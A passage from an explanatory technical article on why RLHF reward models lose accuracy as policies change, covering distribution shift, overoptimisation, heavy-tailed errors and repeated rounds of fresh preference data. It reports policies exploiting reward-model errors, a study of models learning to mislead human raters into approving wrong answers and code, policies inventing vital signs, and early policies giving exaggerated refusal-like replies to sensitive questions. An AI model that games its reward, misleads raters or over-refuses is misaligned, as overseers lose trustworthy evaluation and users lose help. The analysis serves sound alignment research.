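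Shang and colleagues improved the prediction somewhat by ignoring a wrong ranking when all the rejected responses scored below the policy's average, since training would not favour those responses anyway. Giving less weight to comparisons between unlikely responses did not consistently help, so mistakes on unlikely responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so little in their experiments.

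Another approach is to match the benchmark to its use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with the performance of the resulting policies than for other benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*'s PPO runs, even top-scoring reward models gave sharply worse results when they and the policy came from different base models or had trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own model and data, rather than using the leading model itself.

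## How much worse do reward models get on later policies, and is distribution shift the cause?

A reward model's accuracy can fall sharply on later data. In Meta's chatbot project, reward models ranked about 73 percent of pairs correctly in the newest batch they had trained on, but about 57 percent in batches that annotators labelled afterwards. Accuracy may have dropped because the policy changed, or because better responses are harder to tell apart, annotators made more mistakes, or users changed what they asked.

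### Early measurements at Anthropic

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated on held-out pairs, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident. But accuracy was lower on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold.

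Reward models may be less accurate at comparing good responses for three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two responses that both score highly have similar scores. Only the shortage of training data involves distribution shift. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model is less accurate when scores are similar. It is right 88 percent of the time when two scores differ by 2 points, but only 62 percent when they differ by 0.5.

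Bai and colleagues also say that their reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, but the calibration results they cite plot accuracy against the difference between two scores, not how high the scores are. A direct test would compare a reward model's accuracy on high-scoring pairs with its average confidence on those pairs. If both fell together, the model would still be calibrated.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model was less accurate on comparisons from later policies. It ranked 74 percent of test pairs correctly when the responses came from a model without RLHF, 70 percent when they came from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 67 percent when they came from a series of RLHF policies. This decline does not measure performance on unfamiliar text, because the reward model had trained on all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are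 harder to rank. Having less data from the RLHF policies may explain part of the last drop, since they supplied only 22,000 of the helpfulness comparisons (19 percent), while the model without RLHF supplied 44,000 and best-of-n sampling 52,000. Dataset size cannot explain the drop from 74 to 70 percent, because the best-of-n set was the largest.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" looked for reward model errors that a policy exploits. It split the comparisons collected before RLHF in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model that the policies were trained against gave the higher mean score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

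Neither half of the data contained text from the policy in training, so both reward models faced the same distribution shift. The test can only reveal errors that the two models do not share, and Bai and colleagues warn that their failures may be correlated. A gap would also appear without any shift, because training against one model's score favours responses that the model happens to overrate. But if this noise stayed the same size, the gap would be a fixed fraction of the gain in score throughout training. A gap that opens late therefore suggests that the two models agreed less about later outputs, although a small early gap would be hard to see.

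Harmlessness training gave a clearer case of missing data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one in each pair, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. However, a flat refusal may be the least harmful reply. If so, the reward model scored it correctly, and the problem was asking crowdworkers which reply was more harmful.

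### Predicted and actual ratings

The most direct check is to have people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. Bai and colleagues did this and converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which one point of reward is worth about 174 Elo points. The reward model had predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. To find out why, the team calculated the ratings in four ways:

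| Basis of the rating | Conversations | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on held-out prompts | Written earlier by other models | Reward model |
| Mean score in live tests | Written by the two models under comparison | Reward model |
| Reward model's choices in live tests | Written by the two models under comparison | Reward model |
| Crowdworkers' choices in live tests | Written by the two models under comparison | People |

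Moving from held-out prompts to live conversations removed a significant part of the gap. Replacing the reward model's scores with its choices made little difference, so the size of the scores was not the main problem. The remaining gap came from disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same pairs.

Bai and colleagues attribute the effect of the live conversations to distribution shift, but this shift is in the prompts. The effect also does not show that the reward model scored anything wrongly. The policy had improved less in live conversations than on the kind of prompt used in training. The same reward model's scores also showed a smaller improvement there, so to that extent they matched the crowdworkers' judgments.

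Only the disagreement about identical pairs measures the reward model's own errors. Unfamiliar responses, old shortcuts or noisy labels could all have caused that disagreement. A second reward model, fitted to comparisons of the later snapshots, would help separate these causes. If it agreed with crowdworkers much more than the first did on new pairs from the same snapshots, the first model's training data would be the cause.

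Nie and colleagues found that training on older prompts can reduce user engagement in deployment. They trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on prompts from users' conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older models. In a test on real users, engagement depth was 10.6 percent higher for the chatbot trained on recent prompts.

### Accuracy on later batches at Meta

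Nie and colleagues also tested each reward model on comparisons collected after its training data ended. Annotators either judged replies at the end of an existing conversation (static chats) or talked to the character themselves (interactive chats). The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, with static chats before the slash and interactive chats after it.

| Training data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
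|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On batches that came after their training data, the reward models scored 55.5 to 61.9 percent on static chats and 50.0 to 54.6 percent on interactive ones. Guessing would score 50 percent on either. The December reward model did as well on the December batch as on the September one, so the later comparisons were no harder to learn, and their labels were probably no noisier.

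Gradual movement of the policy does not explain the pattern well either, because it should make accuracy keep falling as batches get further from the training data. On static chats, the September reward model scored 57.2 percent on the next batch, 55.8 percent on the one after that and 57.5 percent on the last. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came with the first new batch, even though accuracy could have fallen further.

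Differences between batches could produce this pattern, since much besides the policy changed in the months after launch. Prompts came from recent user traffic. Meta added image generation, first on request and later at the chatbot's own initiative. The questions put to annotators changed in response to user feedback, new features and failures. The responses came from a pool of models or were existing replies rewritten using special prompts. Nie and colleagues say they changed the annotation guidelines only when necessary, but they did adjust them after version 12 overused emoji. Test pairs may also have shared characters or annotators with training pairs from the same batch, which would make batches seen in training easier to judge.

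An experiment could isolate the effect of changing the policy by having the same annotators label the old and new policies' responses to the same prompts, at the same time and under the same instructions. If distribution shift in the responses is the cause, the old reward model should do worse on the new responses, but a reward model trained on the new responses should not.

Version 12's unusually high win rate appeared only on user traffic. On internal traffic, the reward model preferred the new version's reply 43.7 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning of overfitting, and aim to keep win rates below 65 percent.

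### A reward that stayed close to the truth

A recent experiment found much less trouble. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads a mathematics problem and a response and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. The judge answers twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in either order, and the two probabilities are averaged to give p. A formula with two adjustable numbers, a and b, then corrects p:

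> reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)))

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled responses from four other language models, then froze the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small policy, with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They made 100 updates, each using eight responses to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 responses. They also marked every response against an answer key, but did not use the marks in training.

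The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the expected calibration error over the whole run was 0.074. On 500 held-out problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, nearly the same as the 76.9 percent reached with rewards from the answer key. Accuracy with random rewards was only 72.8 percent.

The result shows that a policy can improve without exploiting a frozen reward, but the run was short. In the split-data experiment from Bai and colleagues, the two reward models diverged only after about six times as many samples. In *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score on medical questions peaked around step 240. But some rewards fail sooner. In the study by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the policy that wrote clinical notes was inventing far more vital signs after 128 updates.

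The checkable answers probably matter more than the length of the run. A capable judge can work out the solution itself, so confident wording does little to raise the policy's score, and the easiest way to score higher is to get more answers right. Results from another judge in the study support this explanation. It used the same language model but took its probabilities from next-token predictions. Its calibration error was nearly twice as large, at 0.141, yet its average reward also stayed below the policy's true accuracy, which reached 75.5 percent.

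The first judge did overestimate how often the policy was correct when the problems changed. In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly got wrong. The mean reward was 0.28, but only 17 percent of responses were correct. The judge accepted 9 to 10 percent of wrong answers throughout the run, so the policy had not learned to exploit it.

A change in the base rate could explain the errors in both runs. In the calibration data, 36 percent of responses were correct. The policy was correct more often than that in the main run, where the reward was slightly too low, and less often on the hard problems, where the reward was too high. Code was a separate problem because the judge could not run the programs. Of the programs to which it gave an uncorrected probability above 0.9, only 74 percent were correct.

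Agnihotri and Kapoor did only one run with each reward, trained policies only on mathematics, and did not train against an ordinary scalar reward model. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect a reward model for humour or tact to stay calibrated.

### Harder comparisons and noisy labels

If better responses are harder to tell apart, even a reward model trained on them will do poorly. The experiment by Razin and colleagues, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. A reward model trained only on other models' responses was 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's own responses than on other models'.

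Training the reward model on the policy's own responses recovered 7.3 of the 17.5 points. The other 10.2 points were not recovered, which suggests that the policy's own responses were harder to rank regardless of what the reward model had trained on. These responses came from the policy before any RLHF, so the share recovered could differ later in training.

Noisy labels can make a reward model look worse than it is. If random errors flip a fraction e of the test labels, the measured accuracy is

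> measured accuracy = 50% + (1 − 2e) × (true accuracy − 50%)

If 20 percent of labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90 percent of the time appears to be right only 74 percent of the time. Noise on this scale is plausible, since Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of pairs.

In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair. Measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label, accuracy hardly changed after training on the new comparisons, going from 59.0 percent to between 58.9 and 60.2 percent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to about 71 percent, a real improvement that the single labels had hidden.

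Noise in the test labels can make accuracy fall from one policy to the next only if the noise rate rises. Having several people relabel a sample of old and new pairs would show whether it did. This noise does not affect the policy, so it cannot explain why users lose interest in a new version.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model could also fail because of rare, enormous errors present from the start. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

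Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that makes them occur once in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the mean score by about 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original policy. At a threshold of 1,000,000, a similar change gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, these changes bring no gain in true reward, and the KL penalty does little to prevent them.

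With errors of this kind, a few extreme responses would account for most of the increase in mean score, while the rest of the policy's output stayed much the same. The errors would also appear in a large enough sample from the old policy. If distribution shift were the cause, the errors would be concentrated in text the old policy rarely wrote. Emoji, lists and invented vital signs look more like shifts in style, since they spread through many responses without needing extreme scores.

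The Starling tests described earlier found little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also tested a smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and its scores on random tokens were roughly normally distributed. A reward confined between 0 and 1, like the one in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, cannot have heavy tails.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

The familiar rise and fall of true reward says little about its own cause. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which puts the following quantity in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry loss:

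> implicit score = β × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

DPO does not use a separate reward model to score the policy's new outputs during training. Even so, when Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, quality as judged by GPT-4 generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model reached their best quality within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

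The curve can therefore appear without a reward model that misjudges fresh samples, but poor coverage may still be responsible. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain one comparison that favours A over B and another that favours B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if nearly all the probability goes to C, which appears in neither comparison.

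### Misled raters

The labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with known correct answers before and after policy training. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each.

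RLHF made people approve more outputs but barely made the outputs more correct. With a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, approval of answers to questions about stories rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7 percent of its answers before training and 70.2 percent after. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points.

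Distribution shift in a reward model cannot explain the result for programs, because that experiment did not use a learned reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, a rule meant to imitate how the students checked code. The rule was fixed, so it had no training data for the policy to move away from.

The evidence from stories is much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to the reward model and a newer policy, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and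 they saw no reward hacking.

They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. When they removed the stories again but kept the newer policy and other changes, the policy learned little, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing stories cannot fully explain the original result. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts, which may have inflated the effect on programming.

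Developers need a more reliable judge, such as an answer key or an expert with plenty of time, to tell whether raters are being misled or the reward model is failing on outputs unlike its training data. Misled raters would agree with the reward model about the new outputs, and the reliable judge would disagree with both. In the live tests by Bai and colleagues and in Meta's test of version 12, people liked the outputs less than the reward model had predicted, so misled raters alone cannot explain either gap.

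## What does a round of fresh preference data repair?

When people compare the current policy's outputs, the reward model gets labels for text it previously scored by extrapolation. In the example where long replies ramble, no training reply was longer than 300 words, and the score wrongly kept rising with length. Suppose the policy now writes replies of 600 to 800 words, and labellers judge eight pairs, each pairing a 600-word reply with an 800-word one. The shorter reply is truly 2 points better, so labellers should choose it in about seven of the eight pairs.

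Take the reward model with two slopes to learn, one for the first 300 words and one for the rest. Seven choices against one imply a score difference of log 7 over 200 words, so the best fit is

> second slope = −log(7) / 2 = −0.97 points per 100 words

The old pairs don't affect this number, even if there are 10,000 of them. The score of an 800-word reply drops from 8 to −1.9, close to its true value of −2, and the predicted probability that people prefer it to a 250-word reply drops from 0.996 to 0.013.

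Eight labels determine the direction of the slope more reliably than its size. The chance that most of them favour the longer reply is about 1 in 1,000. But there is a 36 percent chance that all eight favour the shorter one, in which case the loss is lowest when the second slope is infinitely steep.

Fresh pairs can also expose a shortcut. If a reward model scores replies by word count, a policy that exploits it writes padded replies, which labellers can compare with concise ones. But if the policy pads every reply to the same length, no pair shows which kind labellers prefer.

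Misspecification is harder to repair. If the reward model has a single slope for all lengths, adding eight new labels to 10,000 old ones barely changes that slope.

### Where the new labels fall

The choice of pairs matters a lot in the earlier example of the flawed style. That style made up 0.1 percent of the reference policy's responses and, with β at 0.3, 96 percent of the trained policy's. Only a pair with one flawed and one ordinary response can show that the reward model overrates the style.

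| Source of the two responses | Informative pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 2 |
| Both from the trained policy | 82 |
| One from each | 956 |

Pairs with both responses sampled from the trained policy are 41 times as informative as the old data, but most of them compare one flawed response with another. Pairing new responses with old ones avoids this.

Fresh data also tighten the bound on the reward model's mean error, which grew with the factor 1 + χ². If a share f of the training responses comes from the new policy, no response can be more than 1/f times as likely under that policy as in the training data. The average squared density ratio is then at most 1/f, so

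> 1 + χ² ≤ 1/f

In the flawed-style example this factor was 915. If a tenth of the data comes from the new policy, the factor is at most 10, so the mean error under that policy is at most 3.2 times the root-mean-square error on the mixture. This bound applies only to the policy that wrote the new responses, and may not hold for the policy that the next stretch of training produces.

### Early experiments

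In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels by training summarisers on 60,000 labels collected in two ways. In the offline version, every labelled summary came from the original language model. In the online version, labellers also judged the current policy's summaries throughout training. Collection was fastest at the start, with half the labels after the initial set due in the first 29 percent of training.

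According to the paper's introduction, labellers preferred the online policy on Reddit posts 71 percent of the time. The figure in its table of human evaluations is 64 percent, and 65 percent for news articles. Each figure in the table is based on 1,024 texts, with three labellers for each text, so sampling error is small. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry. In the same table, a policy trained with 30,000 online labels was preferred on 60 percent of Reddit posts to one trained with 60,000, which is hard to explain except by luck in training.

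On style tasks, fresh labels made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies each won 50 percent of comparisons for cheerful story continuations, and the online policy won 52 percent for vivid ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. Performance was about the same with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labels, and earlier work had found that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples.

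The original model's poor summaries may be another reason. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of the two datasets. Only 6 of the original model's were accurate on each dataset, compared with 26 and 29 of the online policy's. An offline reward model therefore had few accurate summaries to learn from, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate ones. Cheerful sentences, by contrast, were probably common enough in the original model's output for labellers to find good examples.

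The online policy achieved its accuracy mainly by copying, which the labellers liked, so fresh labels did nothing to discourage it. Continuous collection made such problems harder to catch, because by the time quality checks identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, training the policy against a frozen reward model before collecting the next set of labels.

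Anthropic collected preference data in such rounds in 2022 because it had too few high-scoring responses. A policy trained to raise the reward model's score should produce more of them, which people could then compare. The new data did extend the top of the range. The final reward model scored responses from best-of-n sampling higher than those from the base model, and responses from RLHF policies higher still.

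The first policies from this process won clearly in human comparisons, but they had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Anthropic trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used comparisons of the base model's responses, while the other used an even split of base, best-of-n and RLHF responses. Anthropic then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixed data.

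This is better evidence than the 2019 result because the policies were compared at several points in training, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. Two-thirds of the mixture was new, but only half of the new data came from RLHF policies. The prompts for policy training also differed, since they came partly from each set of comparisons. Anthropic also thought its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

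Meta used weekly batches on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat in 2023, collecting more than a million comparisons over five RLHF versions. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between replies from two different model variants, which made the replies more varied. Citing earlier work, Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can "quickly degrade" without samples from the latest policy, and they gathered new comparisons before each version. In their own results, accuracy rose as the batches accumulated, but this could reflect the quantity of data as much as its freshness.

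They also found that relying on the newest outputs could weaken earlier skills. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat learned only from the previous version's highest-scoring samples, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions largely solved the problem.

### A formula for the gain from several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their overoptimisation curve to predict what repeated rounds would achieve. In a single run of reinforcement learning, the gold reward at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, is d × (a − b × log d). Now split the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

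1. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so it gains (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)).
2. Adding up k such rounds gives d × (a − b × log(d/k)).
3. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total is

> gold reward = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

The last term is the gain from iteration. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, one run to a distance of 10 gives a gold reward of 3.1, while four rounds of 2.5 give 7.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the gold reward.

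The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances add up across rounds. The first assumption is very generous, because it implies that the tenth reward model offers as much room for improvement as the first and is just as accurate on its own policy's outputs. Since b depends on the amount of training data, keeping it constant probably requires a full new set of comparisons each round, so k rounds would need k times as many labels as one. If developers could also choose the best distance for each round, the highest achievable gold reward would be proportional to k. In experiments with several rounds, the gains have instead shrunk from round to round.

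The formula also cannot hold for very short rounds. When a round covers a distance of less than 1, the logarithm is negative, so the term that represents overoptimisation adds to the predicted reward instead of reducing it. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, which they did not measure.

Fresh preference data reduce the losses from moving into unfamiliar text, and b mostly represents these losses. Fresh data do not recover the gain lost to noise in the scores (regressional Goodhart), because iteration leaves the term a × d unchanged.

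### Why one round can make the next more informative

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, January 2026) offers a theory of when fresh data should help and by how much. It analyses a version of DPO in which each round collects labels on the current policy's outputs. Its reasoning about data is relevant to separate reward models too, because DPO's implicit score, like a separate reward model, has to be learned from comparisons.

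The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that every policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Some setting of the weights must give the target policy, which maximises true reward minus the KL penalty. The features must also vary in every direction under the target policy, and coverage must worsen in a fairly regular way as policies get further from the target.

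Coverage here is a number, C. It compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the policy that writes the data, in whichever direction the data are poorest. At the target, C is 1. If the policy's weights are a distance r from the target's, C can be as large as e^(2r). One round then works like this:

1. A policy at distance r from the target writes n pairs of responses, and labellers compare them.
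2. Fitting to those labels gives a new policy whose squared distance from the target is at most about C(r)/n.
3. If n is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target than the old one. Its coverage is better, so the same number of labels leaves a smaller error next time.

The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Let R be the largest initial distance allowed, C the coverage number at that distance, and ε the distance that developers want to reach. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers of labels are

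> offline, in the worst case: at least C/ε²
>
> on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 1,000,000 labels offline and about 39,000 on-policy. The offline learner needs more labels because all its samples come from the first policy, which has poor coverage, while the on-policy learner soon samples from a better policy.

However, the theorem requires the batch size to exceed a threshold proportional to C, so the first policy must produce informative responses often enough for one batch to contain them. If it almost never does, the first round may bring the policy no closer to the target, and the second starts with equally poor coverage. Kim and colleagues propose mixing the policy's outputs equally with responses chosen in advance to cover every feature. In their setting, this removes the dependence on C, and two rounds are enough.

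They also show that the middle batches can be smaller if coverage improves quickly enough near the target. Large batches are most useful at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

The assumption that some weights give the target policy excludes misspecification. The labels must also reflect true preferences, because with biased labellers the same process converges on what the labellers prefer.

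### How developers refresh reward models now

Meta's chatbot project offers the most detailed recent record. Each time Nie and colleagues added a new batch of comparisons to the training data, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from that batch rose by 12 to 17 points. Its accuracy on older batches never fell by more than 2 points, which they credit partly to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent.

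Each new batch mostly improved accuracy on comparisons from the same batch. Adding the October batch barely improved accuracy on November's comparisons, and only the November batch noticeably improved accuracy on the batch after it. Other things besides the policy also changed between batches, so these figures measure the value of recent data in general.

Targeted labels can correct a specific error. Meta's reward model favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi, and the chatbot often answered them in English. Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs to reverse this bias and also changed the data for other training stages. The rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 percent. To keep the reward model from learning new shortcuts, they filter fresh pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and number of emoji.

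*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests different frequencies of refreshing preference data in a controlled experiment. The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulates the labellers. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the initial policy. A periodic method retrains both models after every 25,600 comparisons, and an online method updates both after every 64.

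Both methods that refreshed the data did much better than the offline method with the same number of labels. The best one matched 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000. Besides using fresh data, it sampled 16 responses for each prompt and requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. The often-quoted thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a million labels.

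Fast updates alone did not prevent collapse, as earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, which suggests that the policy update contributed to the collapse as well as the reward model. Their simulated labellers never tire or change their standards, so the savings may be smaller with human labellers.

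Some developers skip fresh comparisons at this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, takes prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset but does not use the old preference labels during training. It scores all the policy's new responses with Skywork, a public reward model. The developers also considered a newer set of prompts with more complex instructions, but the reward model could not score the policy's responses to them consistently.

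## Why do gains shrink and errors return over several rounds?

Training the reward model on fresh comparisons makes it more accurate on the current policy's outputs, but those outputs change again as the policy is trained further. Wolf and colleagues ran the main controlled experiment on repeating this cycle, using four rounds and a gold reward model in place of labellers.

Their policy is Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations. The proxy reward models have 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model has 7 billion. Each round collects 1,000 comparisons of the latest policy's responses and trains a new proxy. The policy then trains for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Every 300 steps, the researchers use both the proxy and the gold model to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts.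 Most configurations have results from eight random seeds, and one has four.

In round one, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the fine-tuned model, and ended up negative. In round four, it stayed positive even at that distance with every method of combining the preference data. Most of the improvement came early, and gains began to level off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting.

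### How much should gains shrink anyway?

Gains would shrink even if every round worked as intended. In the best configuration, the policy restarts from the fine-tuned model each round and trains for 6,000 steps, which limits how far even a perfect reward model could raise the gold reward. Less therefore remains to gain as the proxy approaches the gold model. The gains did shrink as the gap between the proxy and gold curves closed. Training a policy directly on the gold reward would show how close round four came to this limit.

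In the formula that Gao and colleagues derived for iterated RLHF, the benefit of k rounds is proportional to log k, so the gains also shrink. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 units, from two to three 0.41, and from three to four 0.29. The resemblance to the observed pattern is only weak support for the formula, because the formula compares different ways of covering the same total distance. It also assumes that each round starts where the last one ended, so the distances don't add up in this way if the policy restarts every round.

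A logarithmic curve also never levels off, so if gains followed one, a fifth round would add another 0.22 units. Four rounds are too few to distinguish a plateau from a slow rise.

The number three is a poor guide to how many rounds a production system needs. These models are very small by current standards, and both proxies are smaller than the policy whose outputs they score. The gold model's labels also contain no random errors. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, each label on a close comparison would provide only about a quarter as much information, and the reward model would probably need more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

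### The policy leaves the repaired region again

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores at each point in training, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The two distributions became more alike as the policy's outputs approached the reward model's training data, then diverged as the outputs moved away from it. This happened in every round, and fastest in round one.

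We would expect this if each repair covers only a limited region. However, the measure is indirect because it compares the overall distribution of scores, not the scores of individual responses. A proxy that ranked every response backwards could still have the same distribution of scores as the gold model.

Iterated RLHF would settle if it reached a reward model that stayed the same when retrained on the outputs of a policy trained against it. The theory of performative prediction, which studies models that influence their own future data, gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to such a point. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy training generally violates this condition. With β at 0.0001, raising the score of one style by just 0.001 multiplies its odds under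 the optimal policy by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the optimal policy, but the calculation shows how sensitive that policy is to small changes in reward.

Meta's chatbot had the same problem in production, where version 12 got worse even though the reward model had been retrained many times. Even in a series of versions that did improve, human evaluators preferred the new version to its predecessor in only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of comparisons, while the reward model's scores implied 53.6 to 57.6 percent. The reward model kept overestimating the improvement even though Nie and colleagues kept collecting fresh data.

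### Keeping or discarding old comparisons

After several rounds, developers can train the next reward model on all the comparisons so far, on the latest batch alone, or on a sample from every batch. Wolf and colleagues tested all three, restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each time.

| Reward model's training data | Number of pairs | Policies that wrote the pairs | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
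| Round one | 1,000 | Fine-tuned model | Negative beyond about 200 nats |
| Round four, latest batch only | 1,000 | Policy from round three | Positive throughout |
| Round four, sample | 1,000 | All four so far | Slightly better than latest batch only |
| Round four, pooled | 4,000 | All four so far | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

The reward models in the first two rows were both trained on 1,000 pairs, but only the one with recent pairs avoided the collapse, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. This is cleaner evidence for fresh data than the early experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic provide, because those experiments changed other things too.

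Quantity mattered as well. The sample and the pooled data come from the same four policies, but the pool is four times as large and did clearly better. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Their models and data were different, but each batch here has only 1,000 comparisons, so some of the benefit of pooling probably comes from simply having enough data. Developers who collect much larger batches may gain less from pooling. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy alone would show whether the older ones contribute anything besides their number.

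Old pairs should matter in principle, because a restarted policy again produces replies like the ones in those pairs as it trains. In the example where quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, suppose the reward model trains only on the latest batch, which contains only replies of 600 to 800 words. The labels then determine the score's slope for long replies but not for short ones. If the reward model extends the downward slope to short replies, it makes the original error in the opposite direction, giving a 250-word reply only a 0.13 probability of beating a 50-word one when the true probability is 0.88.

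Pooling batches from different rounds limits this kind of forgetting. If four batches make up equal shares of the pool, the earlier bound for mixed data implies that the reward model's mean error under each policy that generated them is at most twice its root-mean-square error on the pool. Training on the latest batch alone gives no such limit for the earlier policies.

The sample had only a small advantage over the latest batch, which suggests that forgetting was mild in this experiment. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the configuration that used only the latest batch was the one with four seeds. With pooling, training each new reward model also takes longer as rounds accumulate.

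### Merging the reward models instead

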